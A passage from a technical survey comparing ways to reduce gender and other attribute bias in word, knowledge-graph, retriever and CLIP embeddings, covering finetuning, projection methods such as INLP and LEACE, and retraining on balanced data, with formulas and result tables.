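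For word vectors, *OSCaR* (2020) separates two whole concepts instead of protecting individual words. It changes vectors only in the plane spanned by a gender direction, $v_1$, and an occupation direction, $v_2$. If $v_1$ is (1, 0) and $v_2$ is (0.5, 0.87), it rotates the occupation direction to (0, 1), at right angles to gender. Other words get all or part of this rotation, depending on where they lie in the plane, and their coordinates outside the plane stay fixed. A word like "he" can therefore keep its gender component. But "nun" is also an occupation, and the rotation depends only on a word's position in the plane, not on whether its link to gender comes from its definition or from a stereotype.

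### Which associations should survive

Even with a perfectly precise update, someone would have to decide which gender associations to keep. Fisher and colleagues found "soprano" more strongly female in Wikidata (0.138) than "nurse" (0.108). Most people would keep the association for "soprano", which describes a vocal range, and remove the one for "nurse". Yet not all sopranos are female, since the graph has two male sopranos alongside 110 female ones. Medical facts, such as the link between men and prostate cancer, are a clearer case for keeping gender.

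*Debiasing Knowledge Graphs*, by Janowicz, Yan and colleagues, shows that identical statistics can call for different treatment. They ran a rule-mining program on DBpedia data about popes, US five-star generals and US presidents. Because the data contained no counterexample, the program concluded with high confidence that all members of the three groups are male. For popes, this is true by definition. For five-star generals, it is true of a closed list, since the rank is no longer in use, so the rule will never predict anything new. For presidents, it describes the past but not who can hold the office. The finetuning update could treat all three groups alike despite these differences.

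Bias scores do not settle which relations to debias either. Keidar and colleagues worry that people who choose these relations by hand will bring their own prejudices, so they rank relations by how much a classifier's predicted professions depend on them. With TransE on a set of about five million Wikidata entities, the position someone plays on a team scored highest (1.21), followed by their sport (0.73) and their given name (0.59). They suggest that one might leave the two sports relations alone, since they are part of a person's profession, and correct only for the given name. This is sensible, but it relies on human judgement to pass over the two highest scores. The ranking is mainly useful for finding candidates, such as given names, that someone choosing by hand might have missed.

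The people who make these choices impose their norms on everyone who uses the model. Janowicz and colleagues take this objection seriously, noting that social norms differ between countries and that debiasing methods could also be used for censorship and manipulation. For example, a government could use the same update to weaken the link between a minority and public office. The researchers ask who gets a say, but do not answer the question.

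Leaving the vectors alone is not neutral either, because the graph already reflects choices about what to record, as Janowicz and colleagues' own data show. They compared the locations of more than a million places in the English DBpedia with population density. The two distributions matched well in Europe, Japan, Australia and the United States, but not in large parts of Asia, Africa and South America, and other language editions had much the same pattern. The objection therefore seems strongest against corrections that nobody announces, or that apply to every use of a model. An operator can avoid both problems by correcting only the predictions that need it and publishing what changed.

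### Nine topics that lean in different directions

Even when everyone agrees on the goal, a single correction can fail because the bias changes direction from topic to topic. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Park, Rong et al., 2026) tested this with questions whose correct answers include at least one man and one woman. A RAG system had to choose between the man, the woman, "Both", "Neither" and "Insufficient information to decide". "Both" was always correct. The paper defines disparity as the share of questions on which the system chose only the man, minus the share on which it chose only the woman.

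The system used the embedder E5-base-v2 to fetch 30 documents and a reranker, a network that reads a query and a document together, to pick the best five. Llama 3 8B then wrote the answer. The system favoured men on four topics and women on five, although over all the questions in the main test it chose only the man 9.3% of the time and only the woman 9.2%.

The table shows the disparity for each topic, with positive numbers favouring men. "Shared direction" pushes every topic towards men, because most topics favoured women. The two retriever columns show the results of finetuning the embedder in the manner of Kim and colleagues, one for all topics together and the other for each topic separately. The last column shows Park and colleagues' own method, which trains a separate reranker for each topic in the direction needed for that topic.

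| Topic | Original | Reranker, shared direction | Retriever, all topics | Retriever, per topic | Reranker, per topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors and filmmakers | +0.0211 | +0.0495 | +0.0322 | +0.0192 | +0.0165 |
| Netherlands | +0.0194 | +0.0518 | +0.0172 | +0.0068 | −0.0051 |
| Medicine | +0.0046 | +0.0084 | +0.0133 | −0.0002 | +0.0058 |
| Literature | +0.0024 | +0.0026 | +0.0122 | −0.0002 | +0.0010 |
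| Computer science | −0.0072 | +0.0043 | +0.0077 | +0.0013 | +0.0043 |
| Sociology | −0.0092 | −0.0019 | −0.0049 | −0.0042 | −0.0019 |
| Former countries | −0.0121 | +0.0041 | +0.0047 | −0.0037 | +0.0041 |
| Human rights | −0.0356 | +0.0104 | −0.0417 | −0.0378 | +0.0104 |
| Southeast Asia | −0.0409 | −0.0255 | −0.0121 | −0.0325 | −0.0255 |
| Mean size | 0.0169 | 0.0176 | 0.0162 | 0.0118 | 0.0083 |
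| Accuracy | 55.1% | 54.8% | 54.3% | 54.8% | 55.2% |

The shared direction reduced the disparity on all five topics that favoured women and increased it on the other four, so the mean hardly changed. The disparity more than doubled on actors and filmmakers, and on the Netherlands.

Finetuning the retriever for all topics at once had a similar result. The disparity shrank a lot for Southeast Asia but grew for actors and filmmakers, and computer science went from favouring women to favouring men by about as much. Training a separate retriever for each topic cut the mean disparity by 30%, so the shared direction caused much of the failure, rather than finetuning itself.

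The remaining difference between the per-topic retriever and the per-topic reranker probably comes from the training signal. The retriever learned from the gender of the person each document is about, but the language model adds its own bias. On eight of the nine topics, the woman's article was more likely than the man's to be among the five documents the language model read, yet the system favoured men on four. Park and colleagues therefore trained their reranker on the language model's answers.

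They gave the language model one document at a time and sampled five answers to each question. If a topic favoured men, a document that produced "the woman" four times out of five ranked above one that never did. Each such pair became a training example. The documents didn't need gender labels, but the two candidate answers did. A single reranker trained on the pairs from all nine topics, each in its correct direction, still failed, with a mean disparity of 0.0175. It mostly followed the direction needed by the majority of topics.

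### The anchor term

The loss for each topic's reranker combines a two-sided update with a penalty for moving scores too far:

$$L = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{P}\Big[-\log\sigma(s_c - s_r) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\big((s_c - s_c^{\text{old}})^2 + (s_r - s_r^{\text{old}})^2\big)\Big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of training pairs, $s_c$ is the score of the preferred document, $s_r$ is the score of the other one, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The logarithm term is the same softmax loss as before, so it raises $s_c$ and lowers $s_r$. The squared terms are the anchor, which pulls both scores towards their old values with strength $\lambda$.

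The anchor gives the update a place to stop. Suppose the two scores start out equal and training can move one up by $u$ and the other down by $u$. The loss for the pair is then $\log(1+e^{-2u}) + \lambda u^2$, which is smallest when

$$u\,(1+e^{2u}) = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$, the scores end up about 1.4 apart, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ about 3.9 apart. With $\lambda = 0$, the loss keeps falling however far they move, as it does in Kim and colleagues' training. (Park and colleagues also divide the score difference by 1.5 inside the logarithm, which changes these figures somewhat.)

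The loss does not measure the disparity of the final answers, so training does not stop at the neutral point. Park and colleagues instead tried four values of $\lambda$ and four learning rates for each topic. They kept the combination with the smallest disparity on separate validation questions, as long as accuracy fell by no more than half a percentage point. At 0.44 GPU-hours per run, trying all 16 combinations for nine topics takes about 63 GPU-hours.

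Without the anchor, the mean disparity was 0.0142 instead of 0.0083, and only four topics improved instead of eight. Larger steps made the disparity worse or reduced accuracy too much on most topics, so smaller ones were selected. For actors and filmmakers, the disparity ended at +0.0223, slightly worse than at the start. The anchor mattered less on a second dataset, TREC Fair Ranking, where the mean was 0.0112 without it and 0.0094 with it. For four of the nine topics there, $\lambda = 0$ had been selected anyway.

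The rerankers were trained only on pairs built from the first dataset, so the improvement on TREC, from 0.0156 to 0.0094, is good evidence that they learned something general. But the direction of each correction had to come from TREC's own validation questions, because six of the nine topics were biased in the opposite direction on TREC. Sociology, for example, measured −0.0092 on the first dataset and +0.0396 on TREC. A topic's bias therefore depends on the questions people ask about it, and an operator cannot rely on someone else's results to choose the direction of the correction.

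The bias also depends on the language model. With Llama 3 70B in place of the 8B model, all nine topics favoured women, so a shared direction would at least have had the right sign for every topic. Per-topic rerankers lowered the mean in that system from 0.0302 to 0.0202, a 33% reduction compared with 51% for the 8B model. The reduction was also about a third with Qwen 2.5 7B or with a different reranker.

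Park and colleagues dropped seven of the 16 topics that had enough people and questions because the bias changed direction between the validation and test questions of the same dataset, which left no reliable direction to correct. The remaining topics are therefore not a random selection, and some are small. The main test has 143,738 combinations of a question and two people, but human rights has only 15 distinct questions and Southeast Asia 21. The large swings on these two topics may partly reflect a few unusual questions.

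The per-topic reranker worsened results on only one topic in the main test, medicine. Many medicine questions ask for details that short biographies leave out, such as a cause of death, and the system answered only 17.7% of them correctly. The language model rarely named either person when given a single document, so medicine produced fewer than half as many training pairs per question as any other topic.

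### Effects on other attributes

Correcting for gender can also change how a model treats religion, race or disability. Kim and colleagues did not measure this, so the most direct evidence comes from language models, which also pass all inputs through shared weights.

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to prefer the correct answers to 3,847 questions about gender stereotypes. They used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of one answer relative to another. The method also compares both probabilities with the original model's, which restrains how far training moves the model from the original. Accuracy on questions about the other attributes rose in all three models. But half of the questions give too little information to answer, so "unknown" is correct. On those, accuracy for physical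 appearance fell significantly in all three models, and accuracy for sexual orientation and disability fell in Llama 3.1 8B.

The overall gains are partly due to Mistral 7B following the answer format more often. Before the training, it often failed to answer with a single letter as instructed, and afterwards it gave single-letter answers more reliably on every attribute. The losses on physical appearance are harder to attribute to format, since valid answers did not become rarer.

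*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) reports 160 experiments that applied four ways of reducing bias to ten models, each experiment targeting gender, race, religion or profession. A score combining coherence and lack of stereotypes improved significantly for the targeted attribute in 20.6% of the experiments, and got significantly worse for other attributes in 31.5% of the comparisons. These figures are weak evidence about finetuning in particular, because two of the four methods are forms of projection and a third only changes the prompt.

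The fourth method, BiasEdit, is the closest to the two-sided update. It changes a model's weights until a stereotyped sentence and its opposite are equally likely, with an extra term that holds predictions for unrelated sentences in place. BiasEdit reduced the targeted stereotypes in 72.5% of its runs, more than any other method, but its results also varied the most. In one run, it reduced stereotypes about an attribute that was not the target but lowered the coherence score by more than 20%. Religion had both the best and the worst side effects, but the test has only 78 examples about religion, so many of these effects may be due to chance.

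### Finetuning for another purpose

Finetuning can also shift bias when it is done for another purpose. For example, companies finetune embedders to match CVs with vacancies, and every such step changes the shared weights. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) audited six embedders of the kind used in job matching. The cleanest comparison is between two finetuned versions of a multilingual E5-base. One was trained to classify pairs of documents as relevant or irrelevant. The other was trained through knowledge distillation to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model, in this case the original E5-base.

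Yadav took 99,000 short biographies from 28 professions and measured the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies within each profession. A lower similarity counts as more bias. The original model scored 0.776. The classification version scored 0.764, which was not significantly lower ($p$ = 0.218). The distilled version scored 0.599, and its similarity was lower in all 28 professions.

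The large drop in average similarity after distillation may have little to do with gender, because the average also falls if a model spreads all biographies further apart, including those of two men. Some distillation losses match only the differences between the teacher's scores, so the overall level of similarity can drift. When Yadav subtracted the average vector from every biography or removed the strongest shared directions, the difference between the two models became unstable and sometimes reversed. Yadav therefore does not treat the drop as conclusive on its own.

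A second test measured how much closer a sentence is to a stereotyped continuation than to one that contradicts the stereotype. For professions, the distilled model had a significant preference for the stereotype (0.0129), while the original (0.0018) and the classification version (−0.0002) showed no clear preference. This supports the claim that distillation increased bias, but the results for other attributes are less consistent. On gender, the classification version scored slightly higher than the distilled one (0.0142 and 0.0132), though only the distilled model's score was significant. On race, the original model's significant preference for stereotypes disappeared after distillation.

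Yadav also describes a statistical error that can affect most comparisons of embedders. An early version of the audit treated every pair of biographies as a separate observation, up to 290 million pairs in one profession, and found a difference of 0.0046 to be highly significant. The pairs are not independent, however, because each biography appears in thousands of them. The final version compares the 28 professions instead. The audit measures only similarities between texts, so it does not show whether a job search with the distilled model would rank women lower.

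## Comparison with removing the attribute by projection

Projection removes each vector's gender component without any training. In the simplest graph models, it gives nearly the same vectors as finetuning.

### Removing a direction from word vectors

The projection method comes from work on word2vec, a set of 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Google News articles. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the step from "man" to "woman" in these vectors was close to the step from "computer programmer" to "homemaker". They wanted to remove associations like this one but keep others, such as the one between "queen" and "female".

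They first needed a gender direction. Subtracting "he" from "she" gives one, but single pairs are noisy. "Man" is also a verb, for example, and one can grandfather a regulation but not grandmother it. They therefore took the differences for ten pairs, such as "woman" and "man" or "daughter" and "son", and computed the main direction that the differences share. If $g$ is this direction, with length one, a word $w$ becomes

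$$w' = w - \lambda\,(w\cdot g)\,g$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes the gender component, and $\lambda = 0.5$ halves it. Suppose the gender direction $g$ is (0.6, 0.8) and a word's embedding is (1, 0.5). Its component along $g$ is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so $\lambda = 1$ gives (0.4, −0.3) and $\lambda = 0.5$ gives (0.7, 0.1). Both coordinates change because $g$ is nonzero in both.

Bolukbasi and colleagues use projection to remove the whole gender component from each word's vector, then rescale the vector to length one. They exempt words like "mother" that refer to gender by definition. In a further step, they adjust pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" until the two differ only along the gender direction, which makes "babysit" equally close to both. This also erases the legal sense of "grandfather", so they offer a softer version that keeps more of the original distances.

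### Projecting professions in a knowledge graph

In a graph, the direction is the difference between the "male" and "female" vectors. In 2020, Bourli and Evaggelia Pitoura published the version described earlier, which changes professions instead of people. Bourli's thesis tests it for gender on part of Wikidata, and for religion, nationality and ethnicity on FB13, a small graph drawn from Freebase.

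The table shows how accuracy changes with $\lambda$. For gender, accuracy is the share of tests on the 40 most gender-biased professions in which the right answer was among the model's top ten. For the other attributes, it is the share of tests on the 20 most biased professions in which the right answer was among the top five.

| Attribute | TransE: before | $\lambda$ = 0.5 | $\lambda$ = 1 | TransH: before | $\lambda$ = 0.5 | $\lambda$ = 1 |
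|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Religion | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Nationality | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Ethnicity | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Full projection lowers performance on the test facts by one to eight percentage points, and half projection lowers it by at most four. The loss is probably smaller for other professions, since the ones tested here have the largest gender components. Some loss is unavoidable because the test facts come from the same unbalanced graph, in which gender helps predict who holds which job.

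The evidence of benefit is weaker. The formula guarantees the fall in the average gender component of the female-leaning professions, from 0.14 to 0.07 and then to 0, so a better test is to look at the ten people whom the model ranks highest for each profession. As $\lambda$ rose to 0.8, more professions gained people in their top ten from the group that the model had previously ranked lower.

### Why finetuning to the neutral point is a projection

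In dot-product TransE, the gap between a person's "male" and "female" scores is $m = (e + r_{\text{gender}})\cdot d$, where $d$ is the "male" vector minus the "female" one. The finetuning step that closes this gap has size $-m/\|d\|^2$, and putting it into Fisher and colleagues' update gives

$$e_{\text{tuned}} = e - \frac{(e + r_{\text{gender}})\cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d$$

The standard projection along the same direction is

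$$e_{\text{proj}} = e - \frac{e\cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$e_{\text{tuned}} - e_{\text{proj}} = -\frac{r_{\text{gender}}\cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d$$

The difference between the two methods' results does not depend on the person's vector $e$, so it is the same for everyone. Finetuning projects each person's vector onto the plane where "male" and "female" score equally, while the standard method projects it onto a parallel plane through the origin. The difference between any two people's vectors is therefore the same under both methods, and so is the difference between their scores for any profession.

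The shift can still change which profession suits a person best. Take the man (0.6, 0.5, 0.2) and the woman (−0.6, 0.5, 0.2) from the earlier example, with $d$ = (2, 0, 0), but let the gender relation be (0.1, 0, 0) instead of zero. Projection moves both people to (0, 0.5, 0.2), while finetuning moves both to (−0.1, 0.5, 0.2). With the same profession vectors as before, projection gives both people 0.40 for engineer and 0.36 for nurse, while finetuning gives both 0.35 for engineer and 0.41 for nurse. Each method treats the man and the woman the same, but engineer scores highest after projection and nurse after finetuning. Finetuning avoids this tilt between professions if the profession relation has the same component along $d$ as the gender relation, and projection avoids it if the profession relation has no component along $d$.

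Moving a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to the neutral point is likewise equivalent to a partial projection with the same $\lambda$, up to a common shift. In DistMult there is no shift, because every term in the gap contains $e$, but the direction to remove is the elementwise product of $d$ and the gender relation. Subtracting the component along $d$ itself, as in TransE, would generally leave a gap between the two gender scores.

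*Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the same connection in the other direction. It trains a classifier $f$ to predict the attribute from a vector $x$, where $f(x)$ is positive for one group and negative for the other, and then moves $x$ to reduce the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}f(x)^2$. A gradient step of size $1/\|\nabla f\|^2$ is exactly a projection if $f$ is linear, but if $f$ is a neural network, the direction of the step varies from one vector to the next.

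### Where the two methods differ

With the original distance-based TransE, projection is cleaner than finetuning. The points equally far from "male" and "female" also form a plane halfway between them, and projecting along $d$ moves an embedding exactly onto that plane in one step. As shown earlier, finetuning also changes parts of the vector unrelated to gender, which projection leaves unchanged.

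Projecting the professions can leave a bias in distance-based models, though. Suppose that, after adding the profession relation, men have a component of 0.6 along the gender direction and women have −0.4. Every projected profession has a component of zero, so women are closer to all of them than men are. Placing the professions halfway between the two groups, at 0.1, would fix this. Models that use a dot product don't have this problem.

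In a text embedder, finetuning changes the network's weights, so its effect can depend on what a text is about. A projection applies the same formula to every text, so it removes the gender component from both "Who is a famous athlete?" and a question about ovarian cancer. But the document vectors don't have to be recomputed. A projected query has no component along the gender direction, so its dot product with a document is the same whether or not the document is projected. An operator can therefore turn the correction on for some queries and off for others.

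Projection also cannot create the reverse bias that Kim and colleagues needed in most of their systems. Raising $\lambda$ above 1 turns male-leaning vectors into female-leaning ones and vice versa. Favouring one group everywhere requires adding the same shift to all queries or amplifying a component they all share.

### Gender that remains after projection

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that projection mostly hides gender bias. After projection, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which lost their gender components too. Most pairs of words stay about as similar as they were before.

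Three tests measured this. The first took the 500 most male and the 500 most female words according to the original vectors and clustered their new vectors into two groups without using gender labels. The second trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. The third compared each profession's original bias with the number of male-leaning words among its neighbours. The table includes GN-GloVe, a method that concentrates gender in the last coordinate during training so that users can drop that coordinate.

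| Test | Projection, before → after | Ordinary GloVe → GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |
| Correlation for professions | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

Gonen and Goldberg worry that a CV-screening program trained on past hiring decisions can learn to prefer words typical of men's CVs, even when none of those words has a component along the gender direction.

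Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noticed this kind of indirect link. In their vectors, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and removing the gender direction reduced the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" by 67%. They also warned that many such similarities are justified. For example, "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they would be close in any sensible set of vectors.

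The main difficulty in interpreting Gonen and Goldberg's figures is that a classifier can predict a word's gender association from its topic. "Nurse" and "caregiver" would be neighbours even without gender stereotypes, so a classifier trained to label "caregiver" as female-leaning can label "nurse" the same way. Reducing its accuracy to 50% would mean removing the topic too. The tests also use only the most strongly gendered words, so accuracy on ordinary vocabulary should be lower. Still, the results do show that a vector with no component along the gender direction can contain plenty of information about gender.

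Kraft and Usbeck extend the criticism to projection in knowledge graphs, and Bourli's own clustering results support it. After projection with $\lambda = 0.8$, clusters of professions were more balanced by religion, nationality and ethnicity, but several were still lopsided. This may be partly because a fifth of the original component remained at that setting.

### Removing everything a linear classifier can read

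*Null It Out* (2020) uses repeated projection. Its procedure, INLP, trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction that the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats this until the classifiers do no better than guessing. For a two-valued attribute, each round removes one dimension.

INLP can remove many dimensions. Its gender experiments used 35 rounds, but *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the line between the two groups' average vectors, protects about as well against linear classifiers. The single projection also changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. INLP did better on a standard test of word associations, but the paper gives reason to doubt that the extra rounds remove subtler bias, because most of their effects appeared after the linear classifiers had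 already failed.

One direction can be enough because a linear classifier, judged by its average loss, can beat a constant guess only if the two groups have different averages. The method in *LEACE* (2023) makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors, measured by average squared distance:

$$x' = x - \Sigma^{1/2}\,P\,\Sigma^{+1/2}\,(x - \mu)$$

$\mu$ is the average vector and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together. Read from right to left, the formula centres the vector and rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. $P$ then picks out the component that separates the groups, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the rescaling before the subtraction.

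If everyone's gender label $z$ is available, *LEACE* gives a simpler formula:

$$x' = x - \Sigma_{xz}\,\Sigma_{zz}^{+}\,(z - \mathrm{E}[z])$$

For two groups, this method subtracts from each man's vector the difference between the men's average and the overall average, and does the same for women using the women's average. All men's vectors therefore move by the same amount, so a man with an unusually strong male component still has a stronger one than other men. Finetuning to the neutral point would remove that difference.

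Embeddings can still contain information about gender when the averages for men and women are equal. Suppose half the men have the value 1 in some dimension, the other half have −1, and all the women have 0. Both averages are 0, but squaring the value gives 1 for every man and 0 for every woman. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier was non-linear, so it might still predict gender after LEACE. LEACE would do better against their clustering test, because two clusters that matched the groups exactly would have the same centre.

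*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can still rank people by gender. If nine men score 1, a tenth scores −9 and all the women score 0, men and women have the same average score, but a randomly chosen man outranks a woman 90% of the time.

The paper also distinguishes a guarantee for the whole population from one that holds within each category of a task. For example, a value could be 1 for male bankers and female nurses, and −1 for female bankers and male nurses. If the four groups are the same size, men and women both average 0, but among bankers the value reveals everyone's gender. This matters for a hiring tool that only compares bankers with other bankers. SPLINCE, a variant discussed in the same paper, preserves the vectors' covariance with the task label, which protects information the task needs but does not provide the guarantee within each category.

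*Shielded Representations* goes further by repeating its projection with neural networks as classifiers, which can find non-linear traces of the attribute. The result still depends on the classifier used. Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021), in *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased*, note that a more powerful model might still detect bias in debiased graph embeddings.

### One direction or ten

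*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what is lost when projection removes more directions. The study used INLP to remove one, five or ten directions from the 512-dimensional vectors of face photographs, and then trained linear classifiers to recover gender, race and age. The vectors came from CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, which places images and captions in the same vector space.

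| Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Race accuracy | Age accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 1 for gender | 92.9% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 5 for gender | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| 10 for gender | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| 10 for race | 68.3% | 19.1% | 47.5% |
| 10 for age | 55.5% | 30.8% | 29.6% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 14.3% | 11.1% |

Removing gender hardly affected race or age, but removing race or age did a lot of damage to the other attributes. Removing ten age directions hid gender more thoroughly than removing ten gender directions. After an earlier method overwrote the 100 coordinates most useful for predicting gender, gender could still be predicted with 94.0% accuracy, so selecting individual coordinates is nearly useless here.

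Zhao, Li and colleagues conclude that bias occupies several directions. This seems to conflict with *LEACE*, which needs to remove only one for a two-valued attribute. The results probably differ because INLP removes the direction its classifier uses, which need not be the one whose removal makes the two groups' averages equal. The small drop from 94.7% to 92.9% therefore reflects how INLP chooses its first direction as much as how widely the model spreads gender.

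Removing directions affected the models' predictions much less than it affected the classifiers. In this test, the models assigned photographs to 52 occupations. With five directions removed, the average difference between groups in how often a model chose each occupation fell by 14 to 16% (from 11.6 to 9.9 points for the CLIP model above). Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Part of the remaining difference may be correct, since this measure also counts real differences in how many men and women in the photographs hold each job.

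After projecting, Zhao, Li and colleagues add the same vector to every image's embedding, taken from photographs of people whose gender was hard for a classifier to predict. This shift is like the one that separates finetuning from projection in TransE, and it had much the same effect. Leaving it out changed the difference between groups by at most 0.06 points but lowered accuracy by 0.25 to 1.3 points.

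### Does the objection apply to finetuning?

In dot-product TransE, finetuned and projected vectors differ only by a common shift, so a classifier can extract the same information from either. Finetuning closes the gap between two scores, but many other combinations of the remaining dimensions can still predict gender. For example, a woman at the neutral point may have played for a women's football club, and her vector still reflects that.

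The objection is, if anything, stronger for text embedders. Kim and colleagues trained their embedder to rank documents about women above documents about men, which requires it to tell the two apart. Past the neutral point, their training rewards the embedder for using gender more. They measured which documents came first and did not test whether a classifier could recover gender from the vectors, but it probably could.

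Whether the information left in the vectors matters depends on who uses them. If a search engine only ranks documents by similarity, people are affected by the ranking, and one can measure its bias directly. The remaining information does harm when someone trains another model on the vectors, such as a CV screener, because that model can relearn the old association. Fisher and colleagues define bias narrowly, as the effect of changing gender while everything else stays fixed, so predictions based on the football club would not count as biased under their definition, but Gonen and Goldberg would count them. Neither projection nor finetuning was designed to prevent such predictions. Kumar and colleagues' repulsion term at least targets neighbours that are close because of gender.

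### A direct comparison in a search system

Kim and colleagues compared finetuning with a version of projection and with random sampling, using the same embedder. Their projection rescales the query's component along one word's vector $p$, which is "female" for gender and "republican" for politics:

$$q_\alpha = q - \frac{q\cdot p}{\|p\|^2}\,p + \alpha\,\frac{q\cdot p}{\|p\|^2}\,p$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the attribute component from the embedding, and setting it to 1 leaves the embedding unchanged. Values as high as 3 were used to push queries towards documents about women or with conservative views.

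Projection controlled the bias of the answers in much the same way as finetuning, with the same straight-line pattern, but it harmed ordinary search far more. The table shows NDCG@1, the measure of search quality used earlier, for the embedder that made each system neutral. The original embedder scored 0.526.

| Language model | Gender: finetuned | Gender: projected | Politics: finetuned | Politics: projected |
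|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.519 | 0.419 | 0.481 | 0.422 |
| Llama 70B | 0.528 | 0.419 | 0.503 | 0.458 |
| Llama 405B | 0.528 | 0.419 | 0.513 | 0.458 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.526 | 0.419 | 0.499 | 0.422 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.526 | 0.419 | 0.526 | 0.506 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.519 | 0.380 | 0.486 | 0.369 |

Finetuning does better than projection in every row, but the form of projection tested is unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtract a component along a difference between female and male words. Kim and colleagues amplify a component along "female" alone, which is closer to the one-sided update discussed earlier. Text embedders usually give even unrelated texts a positive similarity, so much of a query's component along "female" may have nothing to do with gender. Amplifying it would then obscure what the query is about. Using "female" minus "male" might do less damage, but the experiment doesn't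 test that.

Few queries in the search tasks ask for a person, so applying the projection only to queries about people would keep nearly all of the original quality on these tasks. Kim and colleagues mention this option but object that someone would first have to identify those queries. The objection is fair, though identifying them seems easier than training dozens of embedders.

Random sampling drew each document with probability proportional to $\exp(\cos(q, d)/\tau)$. Raising $\tau$ from 0 to 1 hardly changed the bias. Even a larger effect would not have been enough for the gender systems, because sampling can at best make the embedder neutral, and they needed one that favours women.

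### Where retrievers carry gender

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) offers a possible reason why gender is hard to subtract from a finished vector. The paper tests five text embedders on 118 search queries for which gender should be irrelevant. Each document had male, female and neutral versions that differed only in the gendered words. Gendered versions tended to score lower than neutral ones, and male versions higher than female ones.

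The source of the gender signal was found by running an embedder on two versions of a document, copying internal values from one run into the other, and recording how much the relevance score changed. The signal was already present in the input vectors of the gendered words, and it reached the output mainly through a few attention heads, which pass information between words. In the DistilBERT embedders, two heads in the last layer had the strongest effect and three in the layer before had a weaker one. In MiniLM, a smaller model, the effect was spread across more heads.

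The same heads also help match words in the query with words in the document. Replacing their outputs with average values shrank the score differences between versions in general, but not the largest differences between gendered and neutral versions. In many of those cases the neutral word also appeared in the query, as "partner" does in "when is a partner too tall?", so the neutral document scored higher partly because it matched the query better.

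Chen and colleagues then tried to steer the embedders on 100 documents by adding a multiple, from −5 to 5, of the average difference between two versions. Adding it to the input vectors of the gendered words shrank the score differences whether the multiple was positive or negative, but they can't rule out that this was noise swamping the signal. Adding it at the late attention heads worked as hoped, with one sign favouring the female versions and the other the male ones.

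These results fit Kim and colleagues' finding that training only the last one to four layers was enough to reverse an embedder's bias. Projection acts after the heads have combined gender with word matching, while finetuning can change how the heads combine the two. That might explain some of the difference in search quality, but Chen and colleagues studied other embedders and tested neither projection nor finetuning. They also warn that steering these heads could disturb word matching, and finetuning them carries the same risk.

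## Comparison with retraining on balanced data or against an adversary

Retraining on balanced data or against an adversary replaces the biased vectors instead of correcting them. It also changes the profession vectors, because "engineer" should pick up less of a gender component if the engineers in the data are balanced by gender or their vectors are gender-neutral.

### Adding women to the graph

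Radstok and colleagues argue that bias comes from the data, so one should fix the data. They took a small part of Wikidata with 4,905 men and 717 women and added 2,893 women from the full database, aiming for equal numbers of men and women in the five most common occupations. They preferred women whose facts resembled those already in the graph. They then trained TransE and DistMult from scratch and counted the women among the 100 people each model ranked as most likely to hold each occupation.

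The table gives the percentage of women in the data and in each model's answers.

| Occupation | Original: data | TransE | DistMult | Enlarged: data | TransE | DistMult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football player | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 49.5 | 91.9 | 50.0 |
| Politician | 13.4 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 33.9 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| Writer | 24.8 | 25.3 | 28.0 | 34.7 | 74.7 | 61.0 |
| Actor | 57.1 | 61.6 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
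| Physicist | 1.8 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 26.5 | 44.0 | 58.0 |

Both models predicted more women after the change, but the average gap between their predictions and the data grew from about 3 percentage points to 25 for TransE and 16 for DistMult.

Radstok and colleagues suspect that the larger number of people makes the predictions more variable. Chance alone can't explain gaps this large, because a random draw of 100 people from a group that is half women would nearly always contain between 40 and 60 women, and TransE returned 92% women for football. The way they picked the new women may be part of the cause, since a model that selects the "most likely" football players will favour people with typical facts. But that can't fully explain the gaps either, because in a similar test on DBpedia, women made up 57% of the athletes in the balanced data and only 22% of DistMult's answers.

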